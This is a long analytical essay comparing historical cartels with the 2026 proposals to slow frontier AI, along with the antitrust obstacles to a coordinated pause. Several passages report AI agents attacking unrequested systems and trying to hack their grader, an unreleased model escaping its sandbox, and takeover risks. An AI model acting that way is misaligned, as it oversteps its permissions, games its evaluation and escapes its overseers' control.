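The European Commission could fine a steel company that exceeded its quota, so the other companies did not have to start a price war to punish it. Apart from Klöckner, few companies seem to have exceeded their quotas by much.

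The American codes also had an outside enforcer, the government, but it rarely took anyone to court, and the codes made it harder for honest firms to retaliate themselves. If a government does little to punish cheats, giving it that job may be worse than leaving it to the members.

### Power over outsiders

The tin and coffee agreements both included importing countries, and both faced surpluses in the 1980s. Coffee importers could limit what they bought from non-members, and the exporting members still had nearly all of the world's coffee exports when the quotas ended. Nobody limited imports of tin from Brazil, which was not a member, and the tin agreement's members lost much of their market. The two agreements differed in other ways, especially in the tin Council's heavy borrowing, but borrowing less would not have kept Brazilian tin out of the market.

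Quebec's maple syrup federation is the exception, because it has no power over producers elsewhere. It helped protect the province's market share by letting its members produce more as demand grew. A cartel that responds to outsiders this way has to loosen its limits on production.

### Shares that members can revise

Costs and tastes change, so a division of quotas that members accept at first may suit few of them twenty years later. European steel companies could transfer quotas to one another, which let production move to mills that had orders without renegotiating the whole agreement. Coffee exporters could not do this, and the quarrel over shares helped end their agreement.

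Quotas were too easy to change in East Texas, where a landowner could get another one by drilling another well. Transfers avoid this problem because a company can gain quota only from another company that agrees to give it up.

### A way to stop and restart

The coffee agreement survived frosts and droughts partly because its members could suspend their quotas when prices were high and restore them later.

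A drawback of suspension was that it did nothing to stop growers from planting too much. American oil regulators did without suspensions for almost forty years by resetting their quotas every month. Frequent adjustment may therefore work at least as well, if someone has the authority to make it.

### How long other cartels lasted

Eight regimes are too few to test five conditions. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) surveyed studies of much larger groups of cartels, both legal and illegal. The average lifespan ranged from 3.7 to 10 years across samples. Many individual cartels broke up within a year, many others lasted five to ten years, and some lasted for decades.

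The ten-year average came from 40 legal Japanese export cartels, which had active government support. American export associations were also legal but typically lasted 5.3 years. The samples cover different industries and periods, but they suggest that legal permission alone does little to help a cartel last.

Levenstein and Suslow also compared detailed case studies of 19 industries, covering 50 cartels. New competitors were the main cause of breakdown in just over a third of the cartels. Bargaining problems, such as disputes over shares, ended about a quarter, and cheating ended only three.

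Cheating seems to play a larger role in four other samples of international cartels, where cheating and disagreement together caused between 24 and 59 per cent of breakdowns. But those studies group members that secretly oversell with members that openly reject their quotas. The case studies separate the two, and they suggest that having power over outsiders and being able to revise shares matter more than catching cheats. Cheating may be a rare cause of collapse partly because successful cartels work so hard to prevent it. Seven of the 19 industries sold through a joint agency, as Quebec's syrup producers do, and most of them were among the more successful.

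Cartels also seem to learn from failure. Swedish brewers negotiated for a decade with little success before forming a cartel in 1894 that had better controls than earlier attempts. Another, formed in 1906 and backed by a stronger trade association, lasted fifty years. Two statistical studies in the survey found that cartels lasted longer in industries with more experience of them. The failure of Brazil and Colombia's 1936 coffee pact was therefore a poor guide to what coffee producers could achieve later.

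The survey leaves out state-run cartels such as OPEC, so its findings are more direct evidence about steel companies than about tin-mining countries.

### Compensation and retaliation

In *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, Levenstein and Suslow (2011) estimated which features of a cartel made it more likely to end. They separated cartels that antitrust authorities broke up from those that collapsed for other reasons, such as defection, disagreement or new competitors. They also counted it as a collapse when a member gave up on the cartel and reported it in return for leniency.

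Levenstein and Suslow's data covered 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990. The cartels lasted 8.1 years on average, with a median of seven. Just under 10 per cent lasted two years or less. A third of those that lasted more than five years lasted more than ten.

About a third of the cartels had agreed in advance how to compensate members when sales differed from their quotas. Usually a firm that had sold too much bought goods from one that had sold too little. Cartels with these agreements were significantly less likely to collapse. The 19 per cent of all cartels that retaliated against members were significantly more likely to collapse.

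The result for retaliation is probably more reliable than the one for compensation. Levenstein and Suslow counted a cartel as using a practice if it did so at any time in its life. A cartel that lasts fifteen years has more time to adopt a compensation scheme than one that lasts two, which makes such schemes look more helpful than they are. It also has more time to retaliate, so the same bias should make retaliation look helpful, but they found the opposite. Retaliation may still not be what destroys cartels, because Levenstein and Suslow think those that punish their members often have deeper disagreements about prices or shares.

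Compensation helps only if members carry it out, which OPEC+ members often failed to do.

A cartel was also more likely to collapse if one of its members earned too little to cover its interest payments. Such a firm needs money now and cares less about future profits, much like Saudi Arabia when its reserves were running down in 1985.

Monitoring had no significant effect on the risk of collapse, but this is weak evidence that it doesn't matter. Eighty per cent of the cartels exchanged figures on sales, production or prices, which left few unmonitored cartels for comparison. The number of members made no significant difference either, although in theory larger groups should find it harder to cooperate.

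Levenstein and Suslow found that active help from a trade association made collapse less likely. Recent work summarised by CentroCompetencia (2025) suggests instead that associations and consultants may destabilise cartels that have several centres of decision-making. Levenstein and Suslow's result seems stronger because they accounted for other differences between cartels, but it concerns associations that the members already trusted, so a new outside body might not help as much.

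New competitors could undo a cartel quickly. Chinese producers increased their share of the world market for vitamin B6 from 3 per cent in 1991 to 48 per cent in 1993, and the existing producers gave up their agreement in 1994. Tin producers had lost their market much more slowly.

### When firms have nothing to hide

Almost 80 per cent of the 81 cartels ended when antitrust authorities intervened, a risk that a sanctioned cartel doesn't face. Finland, where cartels were legal until the 1990s, gives some idea of how cartels fare without that risk.

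Firms registered their cartels voluntarily, according to the American Economic Association, so an industry missing from the Finnish register may still have had a cartel. *Cartels Uncovered*, by Hyytinen, Steen and Toivanen, allows for this with a model in which researchers can only sometimes observe whether an industry has a cartel in a given year. The model uses the incomplete records to estimate how often industries form cartels and how often existing ones survive. For Finnish manufacturing between 1951 and 1990, it indicated that cartels usually persisted once formed. By the end of the period, almost every manufacturing industry had one.

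Finnish firms achieved this with little help from the courts. In the early 1980s, a court awarded damages in a lawsuit over a cartel contract. Hyytinen and colleagues report that the case led to a 1988 law that voided penalties in such contracts. A cartel therefore doesn't seem to need an outside enforcer to persist, at least when its members can meet openly and write down their rules.

In a subsample of 108 nationwide manufacturing cartels, the contracts of cartels with quotas were more likely than those of cartels that only fixed prices to include rules for settling disputes and for dealing with supply from outside the cartel. Manufacturers thus planned for disputes and outside supply, the two problems that ended most of the cartels in the case studies.

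*Cartels as Shock Absorbers*, by Forsbacka, Le Coq and Marvão, uses Swedish records of legal cartels from 1947 to 1993 and finds that economic shocks and higher interest rates led firms to form more cartels. *Price-Fixing Hits Home*, by Levenstein and Suslow, covers more than 500 cartels that the US government prosecuted between 1961 and 2013 and finds that they were more likely to break up when real interest rates were high. Both findings could be true, since expensive borrowing gives firms a reason to seek higher prices but also makes them less willing to wait for future profits. The studies also cover different countries and legal systems.

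### Caught cartels, chosen cases and paper agreements

Studies of illegal cartels include only those that the authorities caught, so they overrepresent long-lived cartels, which the authorities have more chances to catch. Suppose that half of all cartels would last one year and half would last ten, and that the authorities have a 10 per cent chance each year of catching any active cartel. They would catch 10 per cent of the short-lived cartels and 65 per cent of the long-lived ones. The long-lived ones would make up 87 per cent of the sample.

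Other biases work in the opposite direction. The most successful cartels may be missing from the data, because firms have good reason to confess to their failures first. When the chemical company Rhône-Poulenc was under investigation for fixing vitamin prices, it told the European Commission about a second cartel, in the feed additive methionine, which had largely stopped working because Monsanto, a big producer, had refused to join. Rhône-Poulenc didn't mention a third cartel, whose two members controlled the whole world market for another chemical, and the Commission later fined it for that one.

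Registers of legal cartels avoid some of these problems but have their own gaps. Fellman and Shanahan (2018) examined registers in sixteen countries and found that farming and export industries were especially good at avoiding or delaying registration. Coffee, tin, maple syrup and raisins are all products of such industries, so we may learn little about regimes like these from even the best data on legal cartels.

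The eight regimes in the table are not a random sample either. They lasted about 30 years on average, counting the two still in force, far longer than the averages in the larger studies. Government support probably explains part of the difference. The choice of cases explains another part, because long-lived cartels leave more records and attract more historians. The same bias seems to have affected Levenstein and Suslow's sample of 19 industries, where the mean duration was 14 years but the median was only six.

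A long life also doesn't prove that a cartel restrained output. The coffee agreement spent about ten of its 26 years without quotas, and OPEC members have exceeded their quotas for most of OPEC's history. A British government survey from the 1940s, cited by Levenstein and Suslow, found that firms in some industries had carried out their agreements only in part or not at all. One study found that legal cartels in West Germany cut output and raised prices between 1973 and 1986, but another found that legal cartels in Sweden did not raise prices.

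To measure restraint, researchers have to estimate what members would have produced without the agreement, and Levenstein and Suslow found that few had tried. The two studies of the coffee quotas are exceptions.

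## The 2026 proposals to slow frontier AI

During 2026 the heads of several frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far, publicly supported slowing down. They called this "pacing", meaning deliberately advancing AI more slowly than competition would drive it. By early December some developers had independently delayed work, but they had not agreed on a common limit or on what to count towards it.

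### How the idea spread

*Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 paper by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, proposed that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause some of its research and notify the others, who would pause related work too. They would resume once they understood the danger and had safeguards against it. The scheme could rely on public pressure, an agreement among developers, a shared auditor or a law. Like the coffee quotas, it would restrict members only some of the time.

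Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, later wrote that slowing down had made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. By 2026 models were helping to build their successors. On 4 June Anthropic warned that AI might soon improve itself with little human help, and said the world should have the option to slow or pause its development, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Wants a Global AI Pause If Everyone Else Does* reported that the company wanted a verifiable international system but did not offer to stop alone. In reply, IGP's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) disputed that self-improving software would lead to an all-powerful system.

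In July, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and several of Anthropic's founders. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, but did not call for an immediate one. They wanted government support because each company was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down by itself, a problem that producers also face before they form a cartel.

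OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further in early September, saying he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until developers had shared safety standards (Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*). Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, told staff he might coordinate a voluntary pause with rivals (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*).

On 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing AI development. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was doing more of the research. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and had tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

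Amodei proposed three steps. Developers would give outside evaluators the same access their employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then seek a global agreement. Anthropic committed only to the first. Amodei also wrote that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

Elon Musk of SpaceX replied within about an hour that "Dario is right", as Berkowitz reported. Altman agreed early that afternoon, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed that evening, adding that the details needed working through. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their proposals were an attempt to capture the regulators. Altman had some sympathy with not waiting, saying that OpenAI did not need a new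 law or an antitrust exemption to work on safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

The government's main response was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September, a set of voluntary commitments. According to Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), it called for industry-wide steps similar to his proposal for outside evaluators. The accord does not limit the pace of development, so it does not create a sanctioned cartel. It resembles the reporting rules a cartel might adopt before it sets quotas.

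### Separate delays

By the end of November, two companies, including OpenAI, had reported slowing their own training. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the company had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September, and that this had hurt its competitive position. The two accounts may describe separate pauses or a single one that lasted into September.

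That same day, Anthropic announced that it would start pretraining its next generation of models in January instead of November. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that no safety incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if its work on security and alignment (making models behave as intended) had not progressed enough. The company was also moving more than 100 technical staff to safety work and holding back general releases of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse.

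The companies appear to have decided on these delays separately. Each announced its own, for its own reasons, and neither made it conditional on a rival doing the same. The day before Anthropic's announcement, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for the progress of its Gemini models.

The delays suggest that developers will make some sacrifice for safety. Amodei called six weeks very substantial when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors seem to have been less worried. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Anthropic's shares rose by about 8 per cent in early trading on the news, though investors may have been reacting to other parts of the announcement. It is also hard to know how much progress the delays prevented. As with cartels, that depends on what the companies would otherwise have done, and outsiders have only the companies' word for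 when training would have started.

### What would a quota count?

AI progress has no natural unit that a regulator could count the way an oil regulator counts barrels. About a week after the employees published their statement, the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, set out four possible limits in *How to pace the US frontier*. It called the proposals tentative.

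Its simplest option is a temporary pause, in which developers would have to use all their compute (the chips, data centres and electricity that run AI) to serve customers, and so could not train new frontier models. But a company could generate training data in advance and progress faster once the pause ended, and its engineers could still find cheaper ways to run existing models.

Alaga and Schuett's scheme would instead use failed evaluations to trigger a pause by both the developer and its rivals. A developer that paused alone would fall behind, so it would have a strong reason to test carelessly or hide the result. Making its rivals pause too weakens that incentive but does not remove it, because a developer that conceals a failure can keep working.

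Another option is to restrict how companies divide their compute. The AI Futures Project suggests that at least 70 per cent should serve outside customers and 25 per cent should go to safety research, which leaves at most 5 per cent for research and training that make models more capable. Companies would also have to promise not to train on customers' data or buy AI-generated data. Otherwise a friendly customer could use the 70 per cent to produce training data and send it back.

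Safety research is hard to define, since much of it also makes models more useful. The group would therefore require companies to publish the code and results of everything they run on the compute reserved for safety, with a few exceptions. A company that used this compute to improve its models would then pay for the work alone but share the benefit with its competitors. Because publication would make researchers reluctant to experiment on their best systems, the group would start with a minimum share of 5 per cent and raise it if the research proved useful.

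Regulators could also set a minimum age for the models that do AI research. The AI Futures Project suggests nine months from the end of training. The public would then usually get a model before its developer could use it to build the next one, and the rule would slow progress most when AI was contributing most to research. A model's age is easy to calculate if everyone agrees when its training finished, but that date may be hard to settle if the developer keeps updating the model. Auditors would also have to decide what counts as AI research.

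Anthropic has adopted a much weaker version. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research to make future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly inadequate. If reaching a critical level of capability takes six more generations of models, as he supposes, the 14-day waits would add up to 84 days, and the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would add up to 12 to 18 months. These totals are upper limits, because researchers could keep working with the previous model while they waited.

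Besides the waiting period, Amodei asks for laws on risk assessment, testing, embedded evaluators and the overall pace of frontier AI development. He still regards a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable.

### A ceiling on risk or capability

The AI Futures Project would prefer to limit risk directly, if regulators could run such a limit well. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the chance that a company's work over the coming period would cause an existential catastrophe. The government would require that chance to stay below a maximum, for which the group gives 1 per cent a month as an example. Unlike a limit on compute, this would let a company advance quickly when it had good evidence of safety, and would reward it for choosing safer but less efficient methods.

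One per cent a month is a very loose limit. If three companies each ran that risk independently for 18 months, the chance of a catastrophe would be 42 per cent. With six companies it would be 66 per cent. A ceiling for each company therefore lets the total risk grow as more companies enter, much as quotas for each well in East Texas let total output grow as more wells were drilled. The group treats even this limit as an improvement because its illustrative figure for an unrestricted race is 75 per cent.

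The bigger difficulty is that nobody can measure the risk directly. Texas regulators could check an estimate of demand against the oil piling up in storage tanks, but assessors who put a company's risk at 1 per cent when it was really 5 would have no comparable way to find out. The AI Futures Project expects companies to press for low estimates, and warns that a government could use high ones to punish a company it disliked.

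In November Pachocki suggested a limit that is easier to measure, with perplexity as the shared metric, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (2026). Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next fragment of a text, so a lower score is better. OpenAI tests its pretrained models on private code excluded from their training. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) reports that the logarithm of the score was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and that models began to solve open mathematical problems once it fell to about 0.76. Under Pachocki's plan, developers would not cross a first limit until they could monitor their models' behaviour well enough.

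Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December that each company measures perplexity on its own code, so the scores aren't comparable. He also argued that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for successful answers, and that this might be more dangerous. A perplexity limit would have treated OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 equally, since both scored about 0.904, even though they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability.

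The first objection seems fixable, because an independent body could test every model on the same hidden code. The second is more serious. When industry codes restricted their prices, American manufacturers found ways to compete on packaging, and a developer has at least as many ways to improve a model after pretraining.

*People must remain in control of the future*, a statement by OpenAI's Altman and Brockman, calls for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. According to the passage Downes (2026) quotes in a piece of the same title, these limits would be "evolving", and developers could pass each threshold by showing that they had sufficient safeguards. Downes thinks this amounts to having no limits, which is a fair criticism if each developer judges its own safeguards but too harsh if an independent body judges them.

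### Moving compute to customers

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), published on the AI Futures Project's blog on 18 November, is the most detailed proposal to limit compute. Companies would regularly disclose how they used their compute, and an independent auditor would check the figures. The companies would then shift compute away from capabilities R&D.

| Use of compute | Before, per cent | After, per cent |
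|---|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 64 | 19 |
| Serving customers | 19 | 51 |
| Checking for misuse | 4 | 11 |
| Other research, including safety | 4 | 11 |
| Idle | 7 | 7 |

Capabilities R&D loses about 70 per cent of its compute. About 70 per cent of the freed compute goes to customers, and most of the rest is split between safety research and systems that detect misuse. No chips have to stand idle, whereas Texas left most of its oil wells' capacity unused in the late 1950s.

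Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that pacing of this kind would delay an intelligence explosion (a period of very rapid progress driven by AI improving itself) by a year. The estimate is for a slightly stricter limit than the one in the table, a 15 per cent cap on capabilities R&D starting in January 2027. They say they are not very confident in any detail of the proposal, and they think a year would most likely be too little to prevent AI from taking over. They want governments to use that year to negotiate something more durable.

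A limit on shares also loosens as companies buy more chips. If the company in the table doubled its total compute every year, 19 per cent of the new total would equal 64 per cent of the old one after 21 months. With a 15 per cent cap, it would take 25 months. The company would still progress more slowly than without the limit, but a regulator would have to keep lowering the share to hold its research compute constant. European steel quotas did not have this problem because they were set in tonnes.

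Revenue from serving customers could offset some of the cost of restraint. The company in the table has 2.7 times as much compute for customers after the change. If every developer made the same change, the price of using AI would fall, and the effect on revenue would depend on how strongly buyers responded to the lower price. With a constant demand elasticity of 2, the price would fall by 39 per cent and revenue would rise by 64 per cent. With an elasticity of 0.5, revenue would fall by 63 per cent. An oil cartel faces the opposite condition, because it gains revenue from restraint when buyers respond weakly to price.

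In September 2026, OpenAI temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because it was short of compute, Siddiqui reports. This suggests there was unmet demand at existing prices, but it is weak evidence that the whole industry could sell nearly three times as much.

Developers would still be tempted to cheat despite the extra revenue. They could already move compute from research to customers, but they choose not to because they expect better models to win more business later. If they all cut research together, each would lose less business to the others than if it cut alone. But any one of them could still gain by quietly doing more research than the rest.

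### Where the comparison with cartels is weak

Cartel members restrict output to make money, and they earn more on each sale at the higher price. The main benefit of pacing is a lower risk of catastrophe, which no company can record as income. Members could also find it hard to tell whether their restraint was achieving anything, because nobody can observe a disaster that did not happen.

Outsiders gain when others limit production or slow AI development. Brazil, which was outside the tin agreement, sold its tin at a price that members paid to support. The high price helped only countries that had tin, but safer AI development would benefit everyone, including companies that ignored the limits. Each developer therefore receives only a small part of the benefit its restraint creates. Its shareholders also can't lose more than their investment, however large the harm to others, so a company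 that cares only about its owners will accept too much risk.

The wide benefit does give governments a better reason to enforce pacing than they had with sanctioned cartels. Those cartels usually raised prices for the public, which is why senators attacked the coffee agreement. Pacing would protect the public, and moving compute to customers might even make existing AI cheaper. The public would still lose out from slower progress. Amodei acknowledges this, and writes that his own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

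Breaching a limit on AI progress also has longer-lasting effects than breaching a limit on output. An oil exporter that pumps too much this month can pump less next month, and the effect on the price soon fades. A developer that exceeds its limit keeps what it has learned and can use the resulting model for more research. An OPEC-style plan to compensate for overproduction would therefore work poorly for AI.

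Limits on new capacity are a closer precedent for slowing frontier AI than limits on output, and they were among the more effective terms of the American codes. A blast furnace built in breach of the steel code would have remained useful long afterwards, as a trained model would. But a better training method, unlike a furnace, takes up no space and can be copied in seconds.

Finally, a slowdown reduces risk only if somebody uses the delay to improve safety, whereas a cartel earns its profit whatever its members do with their time. Amodei thinks an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the danger. Developers that kept to every limit but did little safety work would mostly have postponed the danger.

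## Whether an AI slowdown could be made legal

The delays that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in 2026 were probably legal, because each company seems to have decided on its own. A joint limit would be much harder to defend. Texas could cap oil output, and the European Commission could cap steel, because a law gave them that power. No such law covers American AI developers, so ordinary antitrust rules would apply to any agreement they made.

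### Agreements to do less

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Almost any business contract restrains somebody, so for most agreements courts apply the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it. But they treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal per se, which means they condemn the agreement without asking why the parties made it. Price fixing is one of these, and agreements between competitors to limit output are usually another.

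A coordinated pause could easily count as an output limit, because direct competitors would be promising not to develop or release products. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, considers this a serious obstacle even if developers can verify a pause.

An agreement to develop more slowly without stopping is a less clear case. Under Larsen and Dean's plan, developers would move compute from research to customers, so they might sell more AI than before and could argue that the agreement raises output. A plaintiff would answer that AI companies compete mainly by improving their models, and that the agreement suppresses this competition. Courts also don't apply the per se rule to every output limit. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court used the rule of reason to judge limits on televised college football, because sports leagues can't exist without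 some agreement among rivals, though it still struck the limits down.

The rule of reason might not protect an AI slowdown either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition was good for the public, so the engineers could not defend their ban by arguing that it was harmful. The case for slowing AI rests on a very similar argument, that competition makes AI development more dangerous.

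Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI, because the risks are catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who neither buy nor sell it. Developers could also argue that buyers can't judge a model's safety, so a shared safety standard gives them a better product. Courts accept this kind of benefit to competition, but it justifies common safety tests better than a limit on the pace of AI development.

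Developers run more legal risk the more firmly they commit themselves. In Alaga and Schuett's mildest scheme, each developer decides for itself, under public pressure, whether to pause, so there is no agreement for a court to find illegal. A formal pact carries the most risk. Felstead considers separate contracts between each developer and a shared auditor more defensible, although one company's failed test would still stop another company's work.

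The commitments, notifications, inspections and penalties that make a pause more likely to hold also prove that an agreement exists. Stigler noted that illegal cartels avoided quotas for the same reason.

### Carmakers and clean air

Antitrust authorities have pursued companies before for slowing a technology. In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, alleging that they had conspired since 1953 not to compete in developing and installing pollution controls. According to the complaint, they agreed in 1961 not to install a device that captured crankcase fumes on cars sold outside California until the 1963 model year, although they could have done so a year earlier.

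The companies settled that autumn without admitting anything. They promised to license their existing pollution-control patents without royalties and not to conspire to delay pollution controls. Because there was no trial, no court decided whether the alleged agreement to delay was illegal per se. The case still suggests that an agreement can restrain trade by slowing innovation, since nobody accused the companies of selling fewer cars.

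The European Commission reached a formal decision in a similar case in July 2021. Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group had held technical meetings between 2009 and 2014 about cleaning diesel exhaust with a fluid called AdBlue. They agreed on AdBlue tank sizes and how far a car should travel between refills. A car that uses more AdBlue can emit less nitrogen oxide, but it needs a bigger tank or more frequent refills. The Commission found that the companies could have cleaned the exhaust better than the law required but had agreed not to compete on this. It fined BMW and Volkswagen a total of €875 million. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel.

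The Commission treated this as a restriction "by object", roughly the European equivalent of a per se violation. It reduced the fines because it had never before found a cartel based solely on technical development. It also told the carmakers which parts of their cooperation were acceptable, including a standard shape for the AdBlue filler neck. Agreeing on how far to exceed the legal minimum was not acceptable.

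Both groups of carmakers delayed a technology that would have protected the public, whereas AI developers would be delaying one that might endanger it. This makes the developers' motives look better, but after *Professional Engineers* it may not help them much in an American court.

### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay on pacing, four paying users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development and that this makes subscriptions less valuable.

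The complaint in *Buist v. Anthropic* relies on executives' public statements and press reports, with no leaked documents or confidential witnesses. It describes an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). The complaint treats Amodei's essay as the offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. It does not allege that the executives' fears about safety are fake, which makes sense if a good motive is no defence.

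Amodei wrote that some safety conversations would need a government waiver, and Altman then said that OpenAI would not wait for one. The plaintiffs cite Amodei's statement as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk, and Altman's as evidence that they went ahead anyway.

These statements probably don't amount to an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court required plaintiffs to allege facts that suggest a real agreement, because companies often behave alike without one. The four executives endorsed an idea, but they named no limit, start date or penalty. Asking the government for a law or an exemption is also generally protected, even when competitors do it together. The plaintiffs' best evidence may be a statement by OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. That shows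 the companies were in contact, but they could have been discussing safety tests without agreeing on how fast to advance.

Showing harm may be even harder. A private plaintiff has to prove a loss caused by reduced competition, even if the agreement is illegal per se. Subscribers who sued would have to estimate how good the models would have been without the alleged agreement, and what the difference was worth to them. If an agreement delayed a better model by two months, and each subscriber would have valued the improvement at $5 a month, each would have lost $10. Ten million subscribers would have lost $100 million, and could collect $300 million because antitrust law triples damages. But if the companies had meanwhile moved compute from research to customers, subscribers might have received faster service or higher usage limits, which would offset some of the loss.

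Lawsuits over the American carmakers' delays faced a similar problem. In 1973 a federal appeals court ruled that farmers with smog-damaged crops could not claim antitrust damages, because they were not part of the market in which the carmakers had allegedly stopped competing. AI subscribers are better placed to claim damages because they buy the product.

The plaintiffs also want an injunction, for which they need to show only a threat of harm. No court had ruled on any of this by late September. The first big test will probably be a motion to dismiss, which a judge is unlikely to decide before 2027. Even a weak lawsuit can make a company's lawyers more cautious about joining a formal agreement.

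### The request for an exemption

In his September essay, Amodei made the fairly small request that the government mediate talks between developers or at least allow them, by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman welcomed federal safety rules but thought the companies could start without them. The two positions are compatible if the early work consists of sharing test results and safety methods, but they conflict once developers want to agree on a pace of development.

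The companies' later request seems to have been broader. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, they approached Congress and federal regulators about an exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Calling the request "moat-digging" implies that the leading companies want to protect themselves from competitors. President Trump had already rejected calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy".

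David Sacks, who chairs the President's science and technology advisory council, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down and told them to stop asking for an antitrust waiver "so you can form a cartel". He argued that product liability, which makes companies pay for the harm their products cause, already disciplines them. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) also quotes him as saying that "the easiest way" to avoid building superintelligence "is for you to agree not to build it". Section 1 might prohibit the two companies from making such an agreement, so his advice is legally safe only if each company stops independently.

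Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of AI companies that wanted both more regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The two requests are compatible, since an exemption would let developers cooperate while Congress debated a law.

*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence policy bill earlier in the year. But on 15 September the Republican senators Ted Cruz and Josh Hawley both rejected the idea. Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would consent to it, according to *Smackdown for AI companies seeking ‘antitrust exemption’* (Mark, 2026).

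### Routes to permission

An exemption is not the only way to make a slowdown legal. The table compares seven routes with the earlier regimes they most resemble.

| Route | Could it cover a joint limit on development? | Protection from private lawsuits | Closest earlier regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral slowdown | No | Little needed, if there is no agreement | Saudi Arabia as swing producer |
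| Business review letter | Yes, if the Justice Department accepts it | None | Finland's registered cartels |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | No | Lower damages | The Interstate Oil Compact, which set no quotas |
| Defense Production Act, section 708 | Perhaps | A defence for members that follow the rules | Europe's voluntary steel quotas, 1976 to 1980 |
| State supervision | Yes, within the state's powers | Strong, if the supervision is real | Texas oil quotas, California raisins |
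| New statutory exemption | Yes | As much as Congress grants | American codes of 1933 |
| Direct government order | Yes | Strong | Europe's compulsory steel quotas, 1980 to 1988 |

A developer that slows down alone needs no permission, but its rivals can carry on, as other OPEC members did while Saudi Arabia was the swing producer.

In a business review letter, the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a specific plan. The letter does not bind private plaintiffs or state governments, and the department can change its mind. A letter would mainly reassure developers about federal enforcement, and even that reassurance may be hard to get. In April Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the department's antitrust division, said he wanted America to be an AI giant but was wary of unlawful collaboration, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be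 AI giant* (2026).

General guidance would have similar limits. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024, over Ferguson's dissent, and later opened an inquiry into replacing them. Several respondents sought protection for joint work on AI safety. The agencies could use new guidelines to explain when they would assess a pause under the rule of reason, but judges would not have to follow them.

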